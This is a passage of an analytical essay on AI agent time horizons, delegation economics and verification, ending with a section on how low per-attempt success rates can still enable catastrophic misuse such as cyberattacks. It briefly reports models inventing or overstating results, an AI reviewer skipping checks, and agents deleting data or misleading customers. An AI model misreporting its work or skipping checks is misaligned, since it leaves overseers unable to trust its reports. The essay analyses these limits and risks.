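On these figures, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The success rate rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are much less reliable than the 50% figures because they extrapolate the curve from tasks of several hours down to 15-minute tasks.

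The kind of work affected success as much as task length did. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. At the slope implied by the October figures, task length would have to increase nearly 40-fold to lower the success rate from 79% to 25%. Length may explain some of the difference if serving code tends to take longer, but a single horizon for "AI research" clearly averages over very different kinds of work.

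OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't isolate an improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Learning which jobs an agent is good at raises people's success rate without any change in the model, but attempting more ambitious tasks lowers it. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues' *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found a sign of growing ambition among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

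An agent can also complete a task without doing it well. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November post criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. Anthropic uses a different definition, so the two companies' figures can't be converted into each other. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Some of the ratings behind this estimate come from Claude itself.

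### Naam's case against the charts

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (November 2026), compares figures like these with benchmark horizons. Naam used OpenAI's data, along with figures on internal work that Google published in the model card (technical summary) for Gemini 4 Argon. He concluded that at an 80% success rate, benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

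These ratios compare the companies' figures with an estimate for the same models. Naam also compared the companies' figures with the best model available on 1 September 2026, whose 80% horizon he put at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The rough calculation above gives 16 minutes from OpenAI's two published bands, so Naam's figure of 12 is plausible.

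He also argued that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He thought the gap arose because benchmarks need tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, which selects for cut-and-dried work even within computer science. He did not accuse METR of bad faith, and credited it with seeing the problem and trying to fix it.

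Naam wrote an addendum on three objections: that his benchmark horizons are based on an unsuitable index, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied, and that some real requests are impossible. Two other objections concern how the companies' staff choose tasks and who estimates the human times. Some are much stronger than others.

Naam inferred the long horizons in his comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index; METR did not measure them. The research group Epoch AI calculates the index by combining many benchmarks, not all of them about software, into one score per model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 overall but 164 for software engineering, so a software horizon inferred from the overall score would be too long.

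The 26.7-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with METR's own record. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the best 80% horizon would have had to double four and a half times in seven months, or about once every seven weeks. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's November update, it would have reached about four and a half hours, making the gap with OpenAI about 22-fold instead of 133-fold. This objection applies less to the ratio of 33, which implies a benchmark horizon of only six or seven hours if OpenAI's internal figure is 12 minutes.

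Naam couldn't include Anthropic because it had not published comparable data, and he criticises it sharply for that. On Lee's software index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167, three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. That lead is real, but it is a poor reason to suppose that Anthropic's staff see horizons dozens of times longer than OpenAI's do. Only figures from Anthropic could settle whether they do.

**Infeasible requests.** METR checks that its tasks can be done, but researchers don't check this before asking an agent for something. They may ask it to explain a result when the records are gone, or to fix a fault in a system it can't reach. If such requests are equally common at every length, they have the same effect as the strict reviewer at the start of this section. The table shows the October horizons recalculated without these requests, assuming that some share of OpenAI's requests were impossible.

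| Impossible requests | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4 h 8 min | 44 minutes |

Even if a fifth of all requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would be less than three times as long, so the objection explains some of the factor of 33 but far from all of it. The objection also matters only to someone who wants to know what a model is capable of. A manager who can't tell in advance which requests are impossible still has to plan around the 16-minute horizon.

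Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices could bias the comparison in either direction. They may keep the hardest work for themselves, in which case agents would do worse on research as a whole than OpenAI's figures suggest. Or they may do the simplest tasks themselves and give agents the awkward ones, which would have the opposite effect. The requirement that nobody intervene probably biases the figures downwards. Researchers may start with a vague request and correct the agent as it works, because that is quicker than writing full instructions. Such a task doesn't count as an unaided success, even if the agent could have done it alone with a page of instructions like METR's.

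A model's estimates of how long tasks take humans could be badly off, but METR's researchers also estimate these times, and four in five of their estimates are within a factor of four. Errors of that size would not close a 33-fold gap even if they all went in the same direction. Random errors also matter because they flatten the curve, which shortens the 80% horizon.

It matters more whose time the estimates refer to. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, 12 minutes of that person's time could correspond to between one and three and a half hours of a newcomer's. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to between 2- and 7-fold. This is the most generous possible adjustment, because inside knowledge probably helps less on METR's benchmark tasks, and OpenAI's estimates may not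 be for an insider.

Together, these adjustments could account for most of Naam's gap, but nobody has the data to show that they do. They overlap, so one can't simply multiply them. There is also independent evidence that some of the gap is real. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. OpenAI also found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America.

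Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon doesn't show how long a research task a company can delegate without supervision. His claim about growth is weaker. It holds at the 80% threshold he chose, where OpenAI's two bands also imply little improvement, but at 50% the bands imply a doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest reported pace but faster than its seven-month trend from 2019 to early 2025. Someone who wants reliable help with small jobs would therefore see little progress in these data, while someone who wants occasional success on large jobs would see rapid progress.

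### Workers' ratings of ordinary office tasks

Data from outside the AI companies can also make agents look far better than METR's chart does. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested more than 40 language models on over 3,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They estimate that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks of three to four hours in the second quarter of 2024, and on week-long tasks by the third quarter of 2025. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, from that quarter, at 2 hours 17 minutes.

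People with experience of the relevant job gave the answers more than 17,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, by imagining how a manager would see each answer. An answer rated 1 would have to be redone from scratch, and one rated 4 to 6 is useful after some editing. An answer rated 7 is usable without edits but only "minimally sufficient", an 8 is of average quality and a 9 is superior. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as a success.

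They then fit a logistic curve, as METR does. For all models together and a rating of at least 7, it is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.09 − 0.31 × log₁₀ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. The curve is so flat that when a task gets ten times as long, the success rate drops only from 60% to about 52%. With a slope of 0.6, like that of Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, the rate would drop from 60% to 27%.

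A flat curve makes the horizon extremely sensitive to the standard of quality. Mertens and colleagues also publish curves for the two higher standards, and solving all three for a 50% success rate gives these horizons:

| Lowest rating that counts as success | 50% horizon, all models together |
|---|---|
| 7, minimally sufficient | About 55 hours |
| 8, average quality | About 2 hours |
| 9, superior quality | Under a second |

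With the same models and tasks, raising the standard by one point, from work a manager would just accept to work of average quality, shortens the horizon by a factor of nearly 30. The last figure lies far outside the data and in practice means only that the models produced superior work less than half the time at every task length.

The success-rate threshold matters just as much. At the lowest standard, the curve gives an 80% horizon of about seven seconds, which is also far outside the data because the shortest tasks take around ten minutes. On METR's suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is ten times its 80% horizon, while here the ratio is about 30,000. Anyone who quotes the week-long horizon should add that the same models fell short of 80% on almost everything.

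The flatness of the curves also explains why progress looks so fast. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length at a given success rate doubles every 3.8 months, which is close to METR's latest figure. Yet on the same curves, success rates at a given length rose by only 8 to 11 percentage points a year, and failure rates would take 2.4 to 3.2 years to halve. Because the slope is so shallow, raising success at one length from 50% to 58% lengthens the 50% horizon about elevenfold. Mertens and colleagues describe this as a rising tide, in which AI gets somewhat better at everything, rather than a wave that crashes over one group of tasks at a time.

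The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of the flatness. Mertens and colleagues kept only text-based tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. This excludes much of the work that a model could not do at all, which real requests inside a company would include. Somebody then rates the model's written answer, which doesn't have to run as a program or be used by a customer. An error in the middle may therefore lower the rating by a point or two, whereas in debugging it can ruin the whole result.

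Some of the tasks may also be long because they involve a lot of material rather than a chain of dependent steps. Mertens and colleagues tentatively suggest that the slope of success against task length could reflect the number of dependent steps. Success clearly fell with length in about a quarter of the occupational groups they studied. In the rest, they could not distinguish the slope from zero, so a horizon means little for that work. Average success ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

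Errors in the human times may flatten the curve further. Raters reported these times themselves and were not timed, and random errors in their reports weaken the measured link between task length and success. The true curve could be steeper, in which case the 50% horizon of the best models could be well under a week.

These results don't contradict METR's or OpenAI's. A model may well write a barely acceptable version of a report that would take a person a week, and still fail to repair a program that a person could fix in two hours. The study supports "50% on week-long tasks" only for work like the report, though the phrase sounds like a claim about work like the repair.

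### Tasks that need judgment

For some work, no program can check whether the result is right, and people may disagree about it. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and use them to train models by reinforcement learning. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is hard to check. One example is choosing which research idea to pursue, since it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

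METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some tasks of this kind because they matter for automating AI research. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the Princeton reliability study, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised but welcomed the move to more creative tests.

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but a success rate of zero does not show some of the progress. The models had improved a good deal on a finer scale that the graders also used. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". It is unclear how a design can be above the bar but not useful. Perhaps the bar is a minimum standard, like a 7 on the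 scale that Mertens and colleagues used, and METR's staff wanted more than that before they would use a design themselves.

Scoring by experts is slow and expensive, and a horizon needs hundreds of scored runs at many task lengths. Matt Putz, who co-wrote METR's update, expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish. Models have moved from below METR's bar to slightly above it in a year, but for now METR cannot express that progress in hours of a good researcher's judgment.

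## When work that often fails is worth delegating

An agent that fails half the time can still save its user time, provided that trying it costs much less than doing the work. Suppose a person briefs the agent, checks the result and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. The expected cost is:

*b* + *a* + *c* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

Here *b* is the briefing time, *a* the agent's price converted into working time, *c* the checking cost, *p* the chance of success and *H* the time the person would need for the task. Doing the task by hand costs *H*, so delegation pays when:

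*p* > (*b* + *a* + *c*) / *H*

An eight-hour task might need half an hour of briefing and an hour of checking, with an agent that costs as much as 15 minutes of the person's time. The overhead is then 1.75 hours, so the break-even success rate is 22%. At a 50% success rate, the expected total is 5.75 hours, which saves 2.25 hours per task even though half the attempts are useless.

For a 15-minute task with 8 minutes of overhead, the break-even success rate is 53%. With an agent that succeeds half the time, the user would on average spend half a minute more per task than without it.

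*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to OpenAI's benchmark of office work from 44 occupations. On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The paper counted an attempt as a success if graders preferred it to an expert's own work, and otherwise assumed the expert would start again. Including the few minutes the model takes to run, the break-even success rate is about 28%.

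| Model | Success rate | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times an unaided expert | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

OpenAI announced that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that this figure counts only the time the model takes. Even if a model as fast as GPT-5 never failed, reviewing every attempt would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

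The time saved by delegating also depends on the standard of success. When other experts looked at the GPT-5 attempts that had lost, they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest usable. An expert who redid only the bad and catastrophic attempts would redo at most 18% of tasks, and would work about 2.2 times as fast with GPT-5 instead of 1.12 times.

### Why longer tasks can tolerate more failures

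Overhead often grows more slowly than the length of the task. Explaining a week's work rarely takes five times as long as explaining a day's, and a program's tests may run in minutes no matter how long the program took to write. If the overhead stayed at 1.75 hours for a 40-hour task, the break-even rate would fall to about 4%.

The agent from earlier examples, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, would succeed on about a third of such tasks and save its user more than 11 hours per task on average. It would succeed on 91% of 15-minute tasks, but with 8 minutes of overhead on each, it would save less than 6 minutes per task on average. Delegating the short tasks saves a larger share of the time they take, but the user would have to delegate about 120 of them to save as much time as delegating one long task.

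This advantage shrinks if longer tasks also take longer to check. If overhead is always 28% of human time, as in the office tasks above, delegating to the same agent stops saving time when tasks reach just under 60 hours, because its success rate falls below 28%. For some work, such as a long chain of reasoning with no intermediate results to test, the only reliable check may be to redo it, which would make the break-even rate at least 100%.

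Failing at a long task can also do harm beyond the time needed to redo it. An agent that deletes data or misleads a customer leaves damage to repair, and a failure discovered on the last day of a month-long project may cause a missed deadline.

Whether a task is worth delegating can change quickly. OpenAI's estimate of the unaided success rate on its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. The break-even rate for a six-hour task with 1.75 hours of overhead is 29%, so at those success rates, delegating it would have lost time on average in March and saved time in October.

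### Failures that get past the check

So far, the person has caught every failure. Suppose instead that the check on the eight-hour task misses one failure in ten. With a 50% success rate, 45% of attempts fail and get redone, while 5% fail unnoticed. If each missed failure later costs *L* hours, the expected cost is:

1.75 + 0.45 × 8 + 0.05 × *L* = 5.35 + 0.05 × *L*

This exceeds eight hours once a missed failure costs more than 53 hours. The limit depends heavily on how good the check is.

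| Failures the check misses | Delegation stops paying when a missed failure costs more than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 53 hours |
| 1 in 2 | 17 hours |

People also make mistakes they don't notice, so a fair comparison counts only the extra mistakes that come from using AI. Lijo makes this comparison for an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Using AI saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

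A longer check can make delegation worthwhile when a shorter one doesn't. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of missing a fault falls by the same proportion with each extra minute. If an hour's check misses one failure in ten on the eight-hour task, two hours would miss one in a hundred. When a missed failure loses 53 hours, the check that minimises expected total time in this model lasts about 1 hour 43 minutes and brings that total down to 6.9 hours. Delegation is then worthwhile, but only if longer checking really does find more faults, which it won't if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise them.

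In Lijo's model, a sensible user checks less as the AI improves, so the rate of missed errors stays the same until the AI is good enough for the user to stop checking. With illustrative figures, including ten hours to fix a missed error, the user can stop once the AI's error rate falls to about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the user would have to check 352 pieces of similar work and find no errors.

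Users who trust an AI too much skip checks they need. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked short financial briefs against company filings. When Lijo correctly told it that 30% of the briefs contained an error, none of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo instead told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The experiment doesn't show how people behave, but it is relevant because companies increasingly use one model to check another.

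Code with good tests is among the easiest work to check, since a computer can run the tests after every attempt. But tests don't find every problem, and maintainers rejected about half of the repairs that passed them. Design work is much harder to check automatically. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built an AI judge to decide whether clients would accept AI-made freelance projects. According to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. At least 65% of the projects the judge accepted were therefore failures by the human standard.

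In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a convincing picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A reviewer has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to catch this, which takes time and skill with the software.

### Driverless cars

Driving is a short task, but a self-driving car must almost never fail at it. Nobody can check a trip before the car makes it, and a passenger can't redo a trip that ended in a crash. A safety driver can catch mistakes, but only by watching the road for the whole trip. Checking then takes as long as driving, so the break-even rate is at least 100%, and the car saves no labour until it can drive without supervision.

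The success rates in METR's charts would be far too low for driverless taxis. Waymo, the largest US operator, gives more than half a million rides a week. If 99.9% of them went well, about 500 a week would still go wrong. But the cars only have to be safer than the drivers they replace. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers.

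Waymo also limits where its cars drive. In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide while continuing on city streets. It said nobody was hurt. Copies of one system share its weaknesses, so several of these cars are more likely to make the same mistake than several human drivers are.

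### Buying reliability

The simplest response to a failed attempt is to have the agent try again. In the eight-hour example, a second attempt takes 15 minutes for the agent and an hour of checking, so it saves time on average if its chance of success is above 16%. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, retrying until one succeeded would bring the average total time to three hours, instead of 5.75.

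Because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, retries are usually worth much less. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest, which is roughly GPT-5's pattern on METR's longer tasks. After one failure, a second attempt has a 17% chance of success. On an eight-hour task, that chance saves the user 80 minutes of work on average, but the attempt takes 75 minutes of the user's time, so the net saving is only about five minutes. After two failures, the chance falls to 10%, and the user is better off doing the task.

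Retrying is even less worthwhile when each attempt takes a long time to check. In the office-work table, an expert who kept retrying with GPT-4o was less than half as fast as one working alone, because each try took another 109 minutes to review. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation may overstate the slowdown, since a professional would learn from each failure and improve the instructions.

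Running attempts in parallel saves waiting time, but someone may have to choose among the results. If tests can show which result to use, four attempts cost only four times as much as one, but otherwise a person may have to review all four.

Agents can do part of the checking themselves. When researchers told GPT-5 to convert its documents into images and inspect them before submitting, the share of its work that graders preferred to the experts' rose by five percentage points. The Center for AI Safety found that results improved when a separate critic agent examined the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. But a second agent isn't always worth the cost. In another of Lijo's tests, having a cheap model write briefs and a stronger one review them cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write them alone, and the reviewer found nothing to correct.

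Splitting a task limits how much work is lost when the agent fails. An agent with an eight-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed on about 70% of two-hour tasks. If a person divides an eight-hour task into four equal parts and checks each before the next begins, the expected time spent redoing failed work falls from 4 hours to 2.4 hours. Splitting is worthwhile as long as briefing, running and checking take less than about 50 minutes per part.

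Handing work back and forth between people and AI can cancel out this saving. A person who takes over one step in the middle has to understand what came before and explain the result to the agent that continues. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) show that a firm may therefore do best to let AI carry out a whole chain of steps, even if people do some of them better. This fits their data on existing automation, in which AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

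Human intervention often takes less time than retrying or starting again. If a person can repair half of the failures in the eight-hour example with an hour's work each, the expected time falls from 5.75 hours to 4. But the person must be able to tell which failures can be repaired, and must stay available while the agent works.

### When one weak link limits the whole process

The break-even calculation treats each task separately, but most tasks are part of a larger process. Economists use the O-ring model for processes in which every part has to work. Michael Kremer introduced the model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a cook, for whom following most of the steps in a recipe isn't good enough.

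*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. Suppose a process has ten steps and people get each one right 99% of the time. The whole process then succeeds about 90% of the time. If an agent with a 50% success rate takes over one step and nobody checks its work, the process succeeds only about 46% of the time, and it would succeed only 50% of the time even if people did the other nine steps perfectly.

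If a check catches nine in ten of the agent's failures and a person redoes that work, the process's success rate recovers to 86%. A good check therefore answers much of the objection when an agent does only one step. But if agents do all ten steps under the same check, the process succeeds only 57% of the time, because the missed failures add up. A company could therefore end up with an unreliable process even if delegating each step was worthwhile on its own.

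Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation may come in jumps even when AI improves smoothly, because automating one task may be profitable only if the firm automates others with it. Workers can gain from partial automation because they have more time for the remaining tasks, and those tasks become more valuable. Counting how many of a job's tasks AI can do would then overstate how many workers AI displaces.

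Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a related argument to the whole economy. In their model, even if the output of every task but one became infinite, total output would be no greater than the output of the remaining task. They estimate that automation has driven most US productivity growth since 1950, but in their simulations AI accelerates growth slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy progress like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that limit output.

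These dates are speculative. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over each year. The mechanism is easier to defend. Jones observes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026).

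Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which makes verification "the binding constraint on growth". The eight-hour example shows the same limit on a small scale, since even a perfect agent would make the person only 4.6 times as productive if briefing, running and checking still took 1.75 hours.

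People can also skip checking when it takes a lot of work. According to an MIT Sloan article on this work, AI systems produce more code than anyone can realistically review line by line, and it often ships anyway. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which output looks valuable but isn't.

Checking limits delegation more when every piece of work needs it. A company that processes thousands of similar invoices can check a sample and, if the error rate is low enough, trust the rest. Sampling doesn't work for a one-off research project, because good results on earlier projects are weaker evidence about a new one.

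Economy-wide data don't yet show how much these limits matter. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks 12 broad indicators of transformation by AI, and seven showed no evidence of it as of May 2026. Weak links would explain that, but so would slow adoption, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

### Evidence from freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete whole projects that clients once paid freelancers to do. Its 240 projects include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. They took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. Human evaluators compared each AI result with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

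In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many of the failures were basic. Across the agents tested, about 18% of results had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety reported a 15.8% success rate for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

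Better models explain only part of the rise since 2025. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that agents in the first tests had an hour per project and little relevant software. The later tests described by the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and supplied the critic agent and more than 30 professional applications.

Under the break-even formula, an agent with a 2.5% success rate is worth trying on a project of median length only if briefing, running and checking together cost less than about 17 minutes of work. At a 41.3% success rate, the limit rises to 4 hours 45 minutes. The evaluators took 11 minutes on average to judge a result, but they could compare it with a professional's finished version, which a real client would not have.

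The agent's price matters more here than in the earlier examples, because a cheap freelancer is harder to undercut than an expensive lawyer. Half the projects had cost clients $200 or less. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and an agent that spent all of it would need a 75% success rate to break even on a $200 project, without counting the client's own time. At a 41.3% success rate and the same spending, a project would have to be worth about $360 to break even. Some projects will cost much less than the limit, and AI prices are falling.

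On this benchmark, agents do about as well on long projects as on short ones. The Center for AI Safety therefore rejects giving them a time horizon for this work. The similar success rates also mean that the longest projects would be the best to delegate, as long as checking them doesn't take proportionally longer.

The index covers only 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the platform where most of the projects came from, and leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, so it doesn't show that AI can do 41% of remote work. The share of projects an AI completes can also differ from the share of their value. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these had earned freelancers only 1.2% of the total pay. But the index also gives no credit for a result that a person could fix in an hour. Brand and Burnham expect even AI systems with very high scores to change how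 people work rather than replace whole occupations, with people spending more time on planning, delegating and checking.

### Evidence from software developers

METR directly tested whether AI saves time. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues in their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

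The result surprised many people, since agents could by then complete about half of METR's one-hour tasks. METR (2025) worried that readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools were not useful in general. The break-even formula suggests one way to reconcile the slowdown with the agents' success on METR's tasks. METR bases task lengths on how long newcomers take, and a job that takes them two hours may take a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes. With 8 minutes of overhead, the break-even success rate on such a job ranges from 33% to more than 100%.

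The average also isn't much of a guide to individual tasks. Developers did each issue only once, either with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. A developer who could tell in advance which issues AI would help with might have saved time overall by using it only on those.

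METR (2026) reported a second study, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that stood to gain the most from AI.

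Agents also made working time harder to measure. Some developers worked on other things while an agent ran, so the hours they recorded for one task no longer showed how much they got done. Others said that AI changed the quality of their work or which tasks they attempted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer show by how much. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and studies that assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI.

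Neither study measures the value of the finished software, and neither covers the much stronger models of late 2026. Both do count the time developers spend writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes, which a time horizon leaves out. METR wrote in its January list of limitations that turning a horizon into a speedup would require detailed records of how people spend that time, such as screen recordings.

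## When a low success rate is enough for catastrophic harm

A company that delegates work to an agent needs it to succeed often enough to justify the effort of briefing it, checking its work and redoing the failures. Someone who wants to cause harm may need only one success and doesn't care how the failed attempts affect other people, so an agent that fails 19 times in 20 may be good enough.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of carrying out an attack, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds, which is the agent's pass@20, is:

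1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give a better-than-even chance of at least one success, and 45 give a 90% chance. The attempts can come from different people. If a thousand people each make one attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance, there is a 63% chance that somebody succeeds. Catastrophic harm can therefore become likely well before an AI reaches a 50% success rate on a dangerous task.

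Low success rates are hard to measure. An agent that fails all ten of its attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, and testers would need 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. METR's curve is not much help either. For an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives a 5% horizon of about 1,600 hours, while the constant hazard that Ord first proposed gives 52 hours. The longest task in METR's January 2026 suite takes 30 hours, which is too short to show which figure is closer.

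### When more attempts help less

The 64% figure assumes independent attempts, but agents tend to fail the same tasks every time. If an agent always succeeds against one target in 20 and never against the rest, retrying a target after a failure is useless. This protects most individual targets, but an attacker who doesn't care which target they hit could try 20 different ones and again have roughly a 64% chance of at least one success.

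Failed attempts may also expose the attacker. Suppose each failure carries a 20% chance that someone stops the attacker for good. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success, a 19% chance of ending the campaign and a 76% chance of leaving the attacker free to try again. The chance of eventual success is:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19) = 21%

Limiting attackers to 20 attempts hardly changes this, because fewer than one in 200 would make that many without succeeding or being stopped. The table gives the eventual chance of success for other values.

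| Success rate per attempt | 5% chance of being stopped after a failure | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 51% | 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 83% | 67% |

Catching failed attempts works best against unreliable agents. If an agent succeeds on half its attempts and defenders have a 50% chance of stopping the attacker after each failure, the attacker still has a two-in-three chance of eventually succeeding. Stopping one attacker also doesn't stop the others. If five attackers each have a 21% chance of success, there is a 69% chance that at least one succeeds, unless early failures lead defenders to fix the weakness.

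How much an attacker gains from retries also depends on time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that patient attackers can recover from failed attempts and learn from them in ways that hurried ones can't. It cites the security firm Mandiant, which found that attackers in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time, so the 64% could be too low.

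Some harms happen only if several stages all succeed. If an attack has five stages and each works half the time, the whole attack works about 3% of the time, and three attempts at the whole sequence raise the chance of success to only 9%. If the attacker can see which stage failed and repeat only that one, the chance is 51% with up to three tries per stage. If the outcome takes months to appear, or a failure uses up scarce materials, the attacker may get only one or two tries. The success rate of a single attempt then matters almost as much to the attacker as it does to a business.

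Attackers also have to check a model's output. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that a model often overstated its findings and invented results, which forced people to check its work, and that this remains an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Cyberattacks fit the one-success argument better than most other harms, because attempts are easy to repeat and an attacker often learns quickly whether one has worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, runs AI agents on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the agents try to take over. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

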